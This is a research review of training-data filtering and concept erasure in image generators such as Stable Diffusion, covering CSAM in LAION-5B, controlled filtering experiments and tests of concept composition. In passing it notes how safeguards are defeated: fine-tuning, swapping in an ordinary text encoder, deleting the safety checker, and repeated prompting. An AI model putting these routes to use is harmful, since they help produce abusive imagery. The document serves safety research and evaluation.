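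A cut-off of 0.98 removes only pictures that the detector rates as almost certainly unsafe. A picture with a score of 0.9, which means very probably unsafe, was excluded from the data for 2.0 but could be included in the data for 2.1. Stability AI said that the new setting still removed adult content. It may have removed most hardcore pornography, but it must have let through many pictures that the detector rated as suspect. The looser setting applied only to the last part of training, about 8 per cent of all steps for the larger model and 14 per cent for the smaller one.

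Later researchers have sometimes overlooked this history. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) tested version 2.1, found that it still produced nudity, and concluded that simple dataset filtering is not enough. But the last part of 2.1's training used data from which the filter had removed very little, so its output is poor evidence about strict filtering, and the test of 2.0 is better evidence.

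Stability AI reported better anatomy and hands in version 2.1. This suggests that the strict filter had hurt the model's ability to depict bodies, but doesn't prove it, because the company also listed more data and more training among the differences.

Users raised the same suspicion about Stable Diffusion 3 Medium in June 2024. Soon after its release, they posted pictures of people lying on grass with twisted or fused limbs, and many blamed the removal of nude images from the training data. That is plausible, since clothes hide how limbs join a body. But a model can draw bodies badly for other reasons, and nobody seems to have trained two copies of version 3 that differed only in the filter, so it hasn't been established that filtering caused the problem.

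SDXL came out between those two releases, in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues found nothing in its technical report about sexual images in the training data. They think Stability AI went back to training on such images after the backlash, and they infer this mainly from how people used SDXL.

### Abuse material in the source data

Mostaque assumed that the danger came from combining two kinds of data that were each lawful to train on. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B also contained links to child sexual abuse material. It identified 3,226 suspected links, of which outside bodies confirmed 1,008, and LAION took the dataset offline.

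LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes how LAION worked with the Stanford group, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. These child protection bodies keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from illegal images or their addresses. LAION compared its links with more than 16 million hashes, so it could find matches without opening the pictures. It removed 2,236 links and kept about 5.5 billion pairs.

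That is roughly one link in 2.5 million. The true number was probably higher, because matching against a list finds only material that someone has already reported. A classifier such as LAION's detector can flag pictures nobody has reported, but it estimates how sexual a picture is, not the age of the person in it. The strict cut-off for 2.0 probably removed much of this material along with the pornography. The first version had no such protection, and cleaning the list of links in 2024 did not change the models already trained on it. Kamachee and colleagues point out that those models are still in common use.

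### What people made with each version

Kamachee and colleagues compared how much sexual content they found on Civitai for each version. They searched for images using the words "nsfw", "nude" and "naked", and counted the derivative models (fine-tuned versions and add-ons) that had a sexual tag. They grouped 2.0 and 2.1 together as 2.x. The last row of the table is calculated from the two rows above it.

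| | 1.x | 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of sexual images | Little | Strict in 2.0, loose at the end of 2.1 | Not documented |
| Search hits for sexual images | At least 179,345 | 128 | At least 300,000 |
| Derivative models tagged sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Ratio of sexual to other derivatives | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Other derivatives | About 76,000 | About 930 | About 28,000 |

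The image counts for 1.x and SDXL are minimums because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. SDXL's total equals three searches at that limit, so the real number could be much larger. A picture that matches two of the search words also counts twice.

Kamachee and colleagues call this a notable success story for data filtering, and the gap is certainly enormous. For derivative models, 1.x leads 2.x by a factor of about 199. But people made very little of any kind with 2.x. Among derivatives without a sexual tag, 1.x leads by a factor of about 81. The ratios adjust for this, and they differ by a factor of only about 2.5:

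$$\frac{37{,}075}{186} \approx 199 \approx 81 \times 2.45$$

About 33 per cent of the derivatives of 1.x were sexual, compared with 17 per cent of those of 2.x and 41 per cent of those of SDXL. The difference in shares is real, but far smaller than the difference in raw counts.

The image searches suggest a bigger effect. Version 1.x has about 100 times as many derivatives as 2.x, but at least 1,400 times as many hits for sexual images. If the number of derivatives is a fair measure of popularity, 2.x produced less than a tenth as many sexual images as one would expect. It may not be, since a few popular models can account for most of the images on a website.

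Adjusting for popularity could also hide part of the filter's effect. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that 2.0 was "abandoned because it can not generate any NSFW content". If many people left for that reason, the filter also helped cause the missing landscapes and robots, and a ratio leaves out that effect. But people also left because of the artists' names, the unfamiliar prompting and the poor pictures of people, and the counts don't distinguish between these motives.

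Some users may have stayed with version 1 because of the LoRAs they had collected for it. Those LoRAs did not work with the new denoiser in 2.0, so switching meant giving them up, and version 1.5 was still free to download. This would have slowed the adoption of 2.x even if its training data had not been filtered.

Version 2.1 provides a rough test of whether the strict filter was the main obstacle to sexual use, because Stability AI loosened the filter for that release. Yet the counts for 2.x, which include 2.1, are tiny. The late exposure to looser data may have been too brief to teach the model much, or users may have already made up their minds. The encoder and the existing stock of add-ons may also have mattered more than the filter did.

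SDXL's heavy sexual use would support the link between training data and use if there were independent evidence that Stability AI trained the model on sexual images. Kamachee and colleagues infer that it did from the heavy use, so the same numbers can't also test the link. The remaining evidence is a comparison between two generations of Stable Diffusion that differ in several ways, and they acknowledge that changes in architecture and community preferences may have contributed to the difference in use.

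The counts also measure abuse only indirectly, because they cover every kind of sexual image, including drawings and pictures of fictional adults. The 186 sexual derivatives of 2.x show that some people did fine-tune nudity back into a filtered model. The number may be small because the work deterred people, or only because version 1.5 already did what they wanted.

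## How much does removing unsafe training images change what a model produces?

Stability AI changed several parts of Stable Diffusion between versions, so usage figures cannot isolate the effect of its data filter. In a controlled experiment, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (*No Safe Dose*, 2026) trained the same image model from scratch several times on data with different shares of unsafe images. Most of their test prompts were requests for unsafe images. Removing every training image their classifier flagged lowered the unsafe share of the output from 20.6 to 16.6 per cent.

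### One model, seven training sets

The model, PRX, has a denoiser with 1.2 billion parameters and a text encoder, T5-Gemma, whose weights stay fixed during training. Its training images come from three public collections of images generated by other models, FLUX and Midjourney. Friedrich and colleagues ran all 7.94 million images through LlavaGuard, a classifier for nine kinds of unsafe content: hate, violence, sexual content, nudity, criminal planning, weapons and drugs, self-harm, cruelty to animals, and disasters. It flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2 per cent.

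The researchers left one training set unchanged and removed the flagged images from another. In two more, they repeated flagged images until these made up 5 per cent of one set and 9.6 per cent of the other. The other three sets were smaller. Each model trained for 100,000 steps and then generated 10,000 pictures, 1,000 from harmless prompts and 9,000 from prompts meant to elicit one of the nine kinds of unsafe content. LlavaGuard and three other classifiers, including Stable Diffusion's safety checker, rated the pictures. The table gives LlavaGuard's ratings. Its last column shows the rate after further training on safe images, which is discussed below.

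| Training images | Unsafe share | Unsafe images, counting repeats | Unsafe outputs | After fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% | 32.2% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% | 29.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% | 33.1% |
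| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% | 30.2% |

As the share of unsafe images in the training data grows, the rate of unsafe outputs rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the curve that Friedrich and colleagues fitted, half of the total increase occurs by a share of 1.2 per cent. The close fit is weak evidence for that exact shape, because the curve has four adjustable parameters and the data contain only four different shares. However, a later run on a subset of the prompts also suggests a steep start. Removing half of the flagged images lowered the rate from 20.0 to 18.4 per cent, and removing the other half lowered it to 15.6. If that pattern is real, a filter that misses half of the unsafe images achieves less than half of the reduction that removing them all would.

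The differences are small enough that chance could matter, so Friedrich and colleagues trained the filtered and original versions five times each and generated five sets of pictures from every model. The filtered models scored between 11.4 and 20.1 per cent, and the original models between 20.6 and 22.9. In the published table, each version's first row repeats the five figures in its first column, so some entries are probably copying errors. But the two ranges don't overlap with or without those entries, so the effect of filtering looks reliable.

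### Share or number

The number of unsafe images in a dataset, U, is its size N times the unsafe share p:

$$U = N \times p$$

Adding unsafe images raises both their number and their share of the training data, so the two effects can't be separated using the four large sets. One smaller set has the same 96,000 unsafe images as the original data but only a million images in total, and the model trained on it produced 26.2 per cent unsafe pictures, compared with 20.6 per cent for the original. Another keeps the share at 1.2 per cent with only 12,100 unsafe images, and its model produced about the same percentage of unsafe pictures as the original. The share therefore matters much more than the number, at least for training sets of one to eight million images. The model trained on only 100,000 images produced somewhat more unsafe pictures than its share would predict, possibly because its data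 had too little variety.

A higher share also means that the model is trained on more unsafe images. Every model processed 25.6 million images, counting repeats. About 310,000 of these were unsafe with the original data, and 2.5 million with a share of 9.6 per cent. To separate the effect of the share from that of the number of unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on data with a share of 0.6 per cent. It processed as many unsafe images as the model with a share of 1.2 per cent, but its rate was 18.8 per cent, compared with 20.0 per cent for that model. This favours the share as the explanation, although the evidence is a small difference from one training run.

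### Which prompts and which pictures

The training data made no measurable difference to the pictures produced from harmless prompts. For every model, the classifier flagged between 5 and 15 of the 1,000 pictures as unsafe, which is about its error rate. With prompts meant to elicit unsafe pictures, the rate was 18.3 per cent for the filtered model, 22.8 for the original and 29.2 for the model with the most contaminated training data. Data filtering therefore restricts people who ask for unsafe pictures. A safety checker mainly serves people who don't want such pictures, because those who do can remove it.

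Friedrich and colleagues estimate that filtering removes about 35 per cent of the risk from these prompts, compared with a model whose training data they had enriched to 5 per cent unsafe images. Compared with a model trained on the original data, the reduction is about 20 per cent.

Filtering worked better on sexual images than on unsafe images in general. Nudity fell from 4.5 to 2.7 per cent of all generated images and other sexual content from 3.2 to 2.4, a combined drop of about a third. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5 per cent of the flagged training images, yet removing them lowered that category's share of the output by only 0.8 percentage points. Hate and self-harm showed no consistent relationship with the training data. A likely reason for the difference is that a model must learn what nudity looks like from examples, but can produce a hateful picture by combining ordinary things.

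The experiment provides little direct evidence about the two harms central to the debate over open image models. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally train or test on child sexual abuse material, and did not test for intimate images of real people. Their results on nudity are the nearest substitute.

### The cost in quality

Filtering barely changed image quality. Friedrich and colleagues used each model to generate images from 30,000 captions of everyday photographs, then compared the results with real photographs. The filtered model scored 28.1 and the original 27.9 on the standard measure of distance between the two sets, where lower is better. Scores for matching the caption and for appealing to human viewers also barely changed.

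Friedrich and colleagues removed only about one image in 83, and none of their measures tests anatomy in particular, so their result is consistent with the complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose filter also discarded many harmless pictures of people. Removing much more does lower image quality. *Pristine Models* (2026) tested an extreme case with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by treating 131 dog-related classes as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. A model trained only on the safe classes produced worse images of those classes than a model trained on all 1,000.

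### The floor at zero

Unsafe pictures still made up 16.6 per cent of the filtered model's output. LlavaGuard may have missed some of the unsafe training images, so Friedrich and colleagues built a stricter set, keeping only images that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed another 14.7 per cent of the data and lowered the share of unsafe pictures to 13.6 per cent.

They also argue that missed images could not explain the floor, because a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1 per cent of the supposedly clean data. This is weaker evidence than the retraining, since their own results show that 1.2 per cent unsafe images can add four points to the output. Missed images may well account for the three points that the stricter filter removed, but are less likely to account for the rest unless all four classifiers miss the same things.

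The synthetic training images were another possible cause of the remaining unsafe outputs. When Friedrich and colleagues trained on 1.5 million real web images that LlavaGuard had classified as safe, the rate of unsafe outputs rose to 23.1 per cent. The real images also differed in subject, captions and number, so the cause of the increase is unclear. But it suggests that the main experiment, which used synthetic images, may understate the rate that remains after filtering in models trained on web images.

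Changing the text encoder made the largest difference. With ordinary CLIP in place of T5-Gemma, the filtered model's rate was 14.7 per cent, and with a safety-trained version of CLIP it was 9.6. Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023), in *Safe-CLIP*, made that version by having a language model rewrite harmless captions as unsafe ones. They then fine-tuned CLIP so that

$$T(t^*) \approx T_0(t) \quad \text{and} \quad T(t) \approx T_0(t)$$

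where t is a harmless caption, t* its unsafe rewrite, T₀ the original text encoder and T the new one. A request for a naked person in a street should therefore reach the denoiser as a request for a person in a street. Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, report that such fine-tuning often makes CLIP much worse at other tasks, though Friedrich and colleagues found almost no difference in picture quality between the two versions of CLIP.

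Safe-CLIP gives harmless captions nearly the same vectors as ordinary CLIP does, so it works with image models trained on ordinary CLIP. The reverse exchange should also work, at least roughly, so a user of an open-weight model could probably remove the safeguard by swapping the ordinary encoder back in, without any training. Friedrich and colleagues did not test this.

In the first version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to the text encoder, but the revised version puts more weight on the denoiser. They had found a direction in the encoder's vectors that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones, and removing it did not lower the rate of unsafe images (15.6 per cent before, 16.8 after). This rules out only the simplest way an encoder could carry unsafe meaning. They infer by elimination that the denoiser combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures.

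*Pristine Models* fits that explanation. Its model trained only on the safe classes scored 0.02 or less on a measure of how often excluded content appears, while models trained on everything scored above 0.5. Dog photographs contain few of the parts of a garbage truck, whereas ordinary pictures of people contain much of what appears in a violent or sexual picture.

Part of the floor may also come from classifier errors. LlavaGuard flagged about 30 per cent of the pictures from models trained on filtered data after 25,000 training steps, falling to about 16 per cent by 100,000 steps. Further training is unlikely to have made the models less able to depict unsafe subjects. More likely, LlavaGuard misclassified some badly drawn early pictures as unsafe. Friedrich and colleagues report that visual defects triggered it in another of their tests.

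*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) found that people agreed with 88 per cent of its classifier's safety ratings. Four of the five researchers behind *No Safe Dose* had helped to build that classifier, and they used it both to filter the training data and to rate the output. The other classifiers provide a check on its ratings. They all gave the filtered model a lower rate of unsafe images than the original, but their figures for the filtered model ranged from 9.2 to 19.3 per cent. It is therefore much clearer that filtering reduces unsafe output than how much remains.

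Even when a model has a low rate of unsafe pictures, a user may get one by trying repeatedly, and each attempt takes only a few seconds on a home computer. Friedrich and colleagues gave the filtered model 256 prompts and generated 16 pictures from each. Two per cent of the prompts produced an unsafe picture every time, and another 40 per cent did so at least once.

### Fine-tuning on safe images

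Fine-tuning can unintentionally undo much of the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four classifiers rated as safe. Every model then produced more unsafe pictures. The unsafe share rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent for the filtered model and from 20.6 to 26.6 per cent for the original.

Friedrich and colleagues emphasise that the filtered model kept most of its advantage over the most contaminated one, with the gap shrinking from 9.8 to 6.9 points. The comparison with the original data is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to filter, and there the gap shrank from 4.0 to 1.3 points. The model with Safe-CLIP rose by about as much as the one with T5-Gemma but ended 5.9 points lower.

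They suggest that the extra training made the models better at drawing in general, including at drawing what unsafe prompts describe, but they did not test this. If they are right, people who fine-tune an open model only to get prettier pictures will also weaken its restriction, even though they aren't trying to restore what the filter removed.

### Newer models and higher rates

Friedrich and colleagues also ran their prompts through 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026. The share of output that was unsafe rose by about six percentage points a year. Hate and self-harm rose fastest, while nudity stayed roughly flat, perhaps because developers filter their data mainly for sexual content.

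An earlier comparison, *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, found the opposite trend, with the average unsafe rate falling from 20.9 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 14.4 for version 2.1 and 11.3 for SDXL. But it covered only three models, used mostly sexual prompts, and relied on the safety checker, which detects only nudity and sex. A fall in nudity across those versions is compatible with a later rise in other kinds of unsafe content.

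Newer models also understand prompts better, so the rise since 2022 doesn't show that developers became more careless with their data. A model that garbles a request can look safe. Leng and colleagues tested this with 50 crude and convoluted prompts from the forum 4chan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80 per cent of them and for 75.5 per cent of harmless rewrites, so the unsafe words were not the main cause of the damage. Their classifier rated nearly all the damaged pictures from the crude prompts as safe. Five models of a newer type, which combine language and image generation, damaged at most 4.5 per cent of their pictures from the crude prompts and produced more unsafe pictures overall.

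Speed may also matter. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) found that models that generate images in only a few steps are more likely to produce unsafe ones. But on Leng and colleagues' longer prompts, the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a lower unsafe rate than the standard version.

Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which sells the FLUX models and provided computing resources for the study. The paper's argument that rising rates need not mean weaker safeguards suits the company. But the paper's first version named four FLUX models in its chart of rising rates, and the team offers its trained models, pictures and ratings to researchers who request access.

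## Can a model combine concepts that filtering was meant to keep apart?

Composition is a model's ability to combine, in one image, concepts that it saw only separately in training. It lets people ask for a corgi in a birthday hat, but it could also let a model that has learned to depict both children and adult sexual content produce child sexual abuse material. Stability AI filtered the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 because of this risk.

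Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory had assumed that image models produced child sexual abuse material by combining two concepts, not by learning from abuse images themselves, according to their explanation quoted in The Blaze's *Child sexual abuse material found in AI training dataset*. Their report on the abuse images in LAION-5B, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), described training on such images as a more direct cause. Both causes can operate at once. Comparing training images with lists of known abuse images, as LAION did in 2024, addresses only the direct one. The child-safety organisation Thorn warns developers in *Safety by Design one year of progress* that removing abuse images "isn't enough", because the risk from combining concepts remains.

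### When models combine concepts

The clearest evidence comes from toy experiments. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small, which makes eight possible combinations. A model that saw four of them in training learned to produce the other four as well. The last combinations it learned were those that differed from every training example in two attributes, and it learned them suddenly.

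Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness with a simple model. A new combination comes out right only if the model has learned every ability it requires. If the model has a chance p of learning each ability at each training step, the chance that it has learned all n of them after t steps is

$$P = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

If a combination requires three independent abilities and a model has a 50 per cent chance of having each one, it will have all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent each, the chance of having all three is 73 per cent. A developer who tests a half-trained model for an unwanted combination could therefore find nothing, then see it appear after a little more training.

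The model also needed a minimum number of examples before it could control an attribute. For colour, about ten pictures of one kind, such as a blue circle, were enough, while shape took more. Okawa and colleagues suggest that a filter can miss some examples and still work if it leaves fewer than this minimum. However, the minimum for simple shapes is a poor guide to the minimum for photographs of people.

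Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that the variety of combinations in the training data matters more than the number of images. They kept the number of images fixed and varied how many pairings of colour and shape the model saw. When each shape appeared in about two colours, the model got about 40 per cent of the unseen pairings right. At six colours or more, it got all of them right. If the same is true of photographs, web data helps a model combine concepts, since it shows people of all ages in many different clothes, places and poses. A filter that removes one pairing leaves that variety in place.

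Not every pair of concepts combines so easily. In the same experiments, models asked for an unseen pairing of shape and number drew the right shape only about 10 per cent of the time, even after training on three-quarters of the pairings. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) reports that the mechanism behind composition is still unclear, and that some models can draw more objects than appeared together in training while others fail. Nobody can yet predict from theory whether a given model will combine a given pair. Researchers also can't test whether a model will combine children and sexual content, because the test would be illegal.

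### People, sexual content or children

A developer who wants to rule out the combination has to remove at least one of the concepts from the training data. OpenAI did this with people when it trained the 300-million-parameter text-to-image model described in *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). It took several hundred million images from the internet and filtered out those with people in them, along with some violent images and hate symbols. OpenAI published this model but not the 3.5-billion-parameter model described in the same paper.

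The team built the filter for people by labelling several thousand images by hand, converting them to vectors with CLIP and training a classifier on the vectors. They set the classifier's threshold so that it would miss fewer than 1 per cent of people, and found no misses in a separate batch of 1,024 images. A sample of that size doesn't rule out several hundred thousand missed pictures in a dataset this large. Yet when the team tried to generate people with the finished model, it produced no recognisable humans. That fits the idea that a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a concept, but this model was also weak in general, perhaps because its dataset was smaller. It struggled with orange triangles and recycling symbols, which the team had not filtered out.

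Nichol and colleagues also ran GLIDE inside a public program that uses CLIP to steer the image at each step. CLIP was trained on unfiltered data, and together the two models produced some recognisable facial expressions. The program did about as well with another public image model, so GLIDE added little to what people could already make. They describe no tests with fine-tuning.

Removing people protects adults as well as children, but Creţu and colleagues point out that the resulting model is far less general than any existing commercial or open model. Removing only sexual content, as Stability AI did, is less drastic, but it is hard to decide what to remove because people disagree about what counts as sexually explicit.

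Removing images of children from the training data instead gives the developer a clearer criterion, a person under 18, although age can be hard to judge from a photograph. This preserves the model's adult content but removes family pictures and school scenes. It does not protect adults whose likenesses people use in sexual images without consent.

Thorn leaves developers to choose between the last two options. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which Thorn wrote with All Tech Is Human and companies including Stability AI and Civitai, asks developers of open models to "make best efforts" to keep images of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. For models that make people look younger, it rules out any adult sexual content in the training data. Thorn expects the separation to have a significant effect but warns that over-cleaning the data could weaken a model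 in other ways.

In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI promised to separate the two kinds of image. The evidence for doing so was thin. Thorn lists only two studies in support, Okawa and colleagues' work with circles and triangles and a similar study of text models.

### A harmless stand-in

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering children out of the training data, which they say nobody had evaluated despite the public interest in it. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless proxy for abuse material. The filter removed children but left glasses, which stood in for sexual content, and the researchers tested whether the model could still produce a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether that person looks like a child.

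The researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding images of children, using about 12,000 hand-labelled images from two collections. CC3M is a general set of captioned web images, of which they could download 2.3 million. LAION-Face contains images with human faces, of which they obtained 34.3 million. Some methods searched the captions for words, some estimated ages from faces, and some used a model that answers questions about an image.

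On CC3M, the best method that used only captions found 59 per cent of the images with children, and the best that used only the images themselves found 88 per cent. Combining the two raised this to 94 per cent, the highest figure on either collection. The combined detector also flagged 35 per cent of the images without children, and these made up about two-thirds of everything it flagged in the test. If 7 per cent of two billion images show children, a filter that finds 94 per cent of them would still miss about 8.5 million.

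The best detector for LAION-Face would have needed almost 12,000 days to label the images one after another, so Creţu and colleagues used the CC3M detector on both collections. On LAION-Face it found only 87.3 per cent of the children. Their estimates imply that filtering cut the share of images showing children from about 7 to 0.6 per cent in CC3M, and from about 12 to 2 per cent in LAION-Face.

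They then trained one model on each full collection and one on its filtered version, using the design of the first Stable Diffusion. As is usual, they trained only the denoiser from scratch. The models in each pair had the same starting weights, settings and order of images, so any difference between them was probably due to the filter.

### Counting attempts

Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses. A picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it did. Let r be the share of pictures that succeed. If attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 minus that. Q, the number of attempts in the researchers' formula for a secure model, is the smallest n for which

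$$1-(1-r)^n \geq \alpha$$

where α is how sure of success the user wants to be. The researchers set it at 0.95.

Suppose one picture in five succeeds, so r = 0.2. After 13 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹³, or 94.5 per cent, just short of the target. After 14, it is 95.6 per cent, so Q = 14. Most users would succeed sooner, since the average wait for a first success is 1/r, or five attempts.

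### What filtering changed

Filtering made the proxy harder to produce, but not by enough to matter to someone willing to try repeatedly. It took at most 12 prompts with the filtered CC3M model and at most 9 with the filtered LAION-Face model. Twelve prompts correspond to a success rate of about 23 per cent and take a minute at five seconds a picture.

Creţu and colleagues take the lower figure for LAION-Face as confirmation that filters are less effective on larger datasets. But their detector also missed children in LAION-Face at twice the rate it did in CC3M, and children made up more than three times as large a share of the filtered data. These differences could explain the lower figure even if dataset size had no effect.

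The filter had a larger effect on how old the children looked. Raters judged the children to be about seven and a half on average in the unfiltered models' pictures and about 15 in the filtered models' pictures. After the researchers adjusted for style and image quality, the gap was at least six years with every kind of prompt they tried. A 15-year-old is still a minor, so the equivalent sexual image would still be abuse material. But some of the successes may be doubtful, because raters can't reliably tell a 15-year-old from an adult in a generated picture.

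Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary pictures of children removed most of the added difficulty. The filtered LAION-Face model then needed the same number of prompts as the unfiltered one, and the filtered CC3M model needed one more. Some of the age difference remained, with the filtered models' children looking older than the unfiltered models' by 2.6 years for CC3M and 3.3 years for LAION-Face.

Creţu and colleagues also adapted the models to the likenesses of three child actors who had become famous after the training images were collected. Raters were about equally confident that the pictures showed the right child, and that the child wore glasses, whether the models were filtered or unfiltered. The test used ten pictures per child from each model and five raters from the team, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that filtering out children in general does little to protect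 a particular child whose photographs someone already has.

### A concept the model had never seen

All of these filtered models had still been trained on some images of children. To test the effect of a perfect filter, the researchers chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that could not have been in Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data because it first appeared in November 2022, after the model's release. They could not generate a picture of it by name or by description. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 images, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses.

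The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so the team repeated the test with the letters scrambled. Fine-tuning the denoiser alone brought the character back, and the model could place it in a forest but not reliably put glasses on it. When the researchers also fine-tuned the text encoder, 85 of 100 pictures succeeded. Both networks evidently contribute to composition, and an owner of the weights can retrain both.

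This result seems to conflict with Okawa and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning was "generally insufficient" for teaching their model new abilities, but they had deliberately arranged the training data so that the model confused one attribute with another. Stable Diffusion could already generate cats, cartoons and glasses, and only had to learn one more character. A model trained without images of children would be in a similar position, because it could still generate adults.

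### Playgrounds and mothers

Removing images of children from the training data also removes whatever else is in those images. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face had more trouble generating playgrounds than the unfiltered model, probably because every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds are mostly children's. Filtering had no such effect with CC3M, which has many images without people.

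Pictures of a "mother" became slightly easier to get, perhaps because the model no longer had to learn scenes with children, but the mothers looked older. The filtered LAION-Face model also generated more paintings and other stylised pictures for "mother" and "woman", which suggests that it had become worse at making photographs of women. Changes in a standard measure of image quality were statistically insignificant in all but two cases, because the measure averages over many subjects, which hides damage to a few.

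False alarms caused only some of the problems. When Creţu and colleagues trained more models using detectors that wrongly flagged fewer pictures, two of the problems on LAION-Face disappeared, but new ones appeared on CC3M, including fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers. The researchers expect larger datasets to make the missing subjects easier to produce again, but not to correct the bias in how those subjects look. If a filter removes young mothers more often than old ones, adding more data filtered the same way won't restore the balance.

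### Does filtering give open models no protection?

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering methods offer "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open ...". They did find close to no protection against someone who fine-tunes the model, apart from the remaining age difference and one extra prompt. But someone who downloads the model and only types prompts faces the same small obstacle that they call limited protection on a hosted service with no other safeguards. Creţu is more exact in her summary for CISPA, the German research centre where she works, which describes filtering as "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

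The proxy doesn't settle whether a model can combine concepts it has never seen together. The filter missed thousands of pictures of children in CC3M and about half a million in LAION-Face. Some of those children were presumably wearing glasses, so the filtered models may have seen the combination that the researchers asked for. A developer who also removed known abuse images would leave far fewer examples, if any, of the combination that the proxy stands for. Only the Sprigatito test rules out such leftovers, but it used a cartoon character and relied on labels from one member of the team.

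Glasses may also be an easy case. They cover a small part of the face and look much the same on children and adults, whereas sexual content involves the whole body and its pose. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that the real material is more complex and that models may handle it differently. If that material is harder to compose, their count of prompts understates what filtering achieves.

The size of the models probably biases the result the other way. The researchers trained theirs on at most 34 million images, while commercial developers use billions and can afford larger networks. Commercial models should therefore combine concepts better, and a filter with the same detection rate would leave more images of children in their training data. On the other hand, a company with enough money could check images by hand and miss fewer. The researchers did not test a filter that removes sexual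 content and keeps images of children, which is the choice Stability AI made. The Sprigatito result suggests that fine-tuning would defeat that filter too, but it doesn't show how many prompts it would take for such a model to combine the two concepts without fine-tuning.

Creţu and colleagues also assume a determined user. They argue that people who seek abuse material already break the law, share tools and may be willing to wait days for a result. That assumption is sound for judging whether a model is secure, but it doesn't describe everyone who makes these images, since Thorn reports that children use them to bully other children. A teenager acting on impulse is less likely to fine-tune a model, though he may not need to if someone has already shared a fine-tuned one. The experiment measured how many attempts success takes, not how many people would give up first, so it cannot settle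 whether a small obstacle still reduces harm.

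## How is a concept erased from a trained model?

A developer who filters training data has to decide what to remove before training begins. Fixing a problem discovered later means training again from scratch, and training Stable Diffusion 2.0 took about 150,000 hours of graphics processor time, according to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Concept erasure avoids this retraining by altering the weights of a finished model. A user can remove the safety checker by deleting a line of code, but can't undo erasure that way because the model uses the altered weights to generate images.

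Most of the standard methods date from 2023 and 2024, when researchers worked mainly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Some train the denoiser to steer away from the concept, some weaken its response to the concept's name, and some calculate the new weights directly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers have measured the damage these methods do and adapted them to newer models such as FLUX.

### Steering with guidance

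Several erasure methods build on a technique that image programs already used to make pictures follow their prompts. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train one network to estimate noise both with and without a caption, by replacing the caption with a blank for a random share of the training images. To make a picture, the program combines the two estimates at every step:

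$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)\,]$$

ε(z_t) is the estimate with a blank prompt, ε(z_t, c) is the estimate with the prompt c, and s is the guidance scale. The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes. With s = 1, the program uses the prompted estimate unchanged. Stable Diffusion users often set s to about 7.5, which exaggerates the prompt's contribution, so the pictures match the prompt better but vary less.

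An earlier version of the technique needed a separate classifier to measure how well a half-finished picture matched the prompt. Ho and Salimans didn't need one because the two estimates already contain that information. Removing the estimated noise makes a picture more probable under the model, so the difference between the estimates indicates which changes would make the picture match c better, and a negative s would make it match worse.

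### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, used this idea to steer away from unwanted content. Their program makes a third noise estimate at each step, from a fixed text that lists 20 unwanted things, including nudity, blood and weapons. With c_p for the user's prompt and c_S for the list, the formula becomes

$$\bar\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + s\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon(z_t) - \gamma\,], \qquad \gamma = \mu\,[\,\epsilon(z_t, c_S) - \epsilon(z_t)\,]$$

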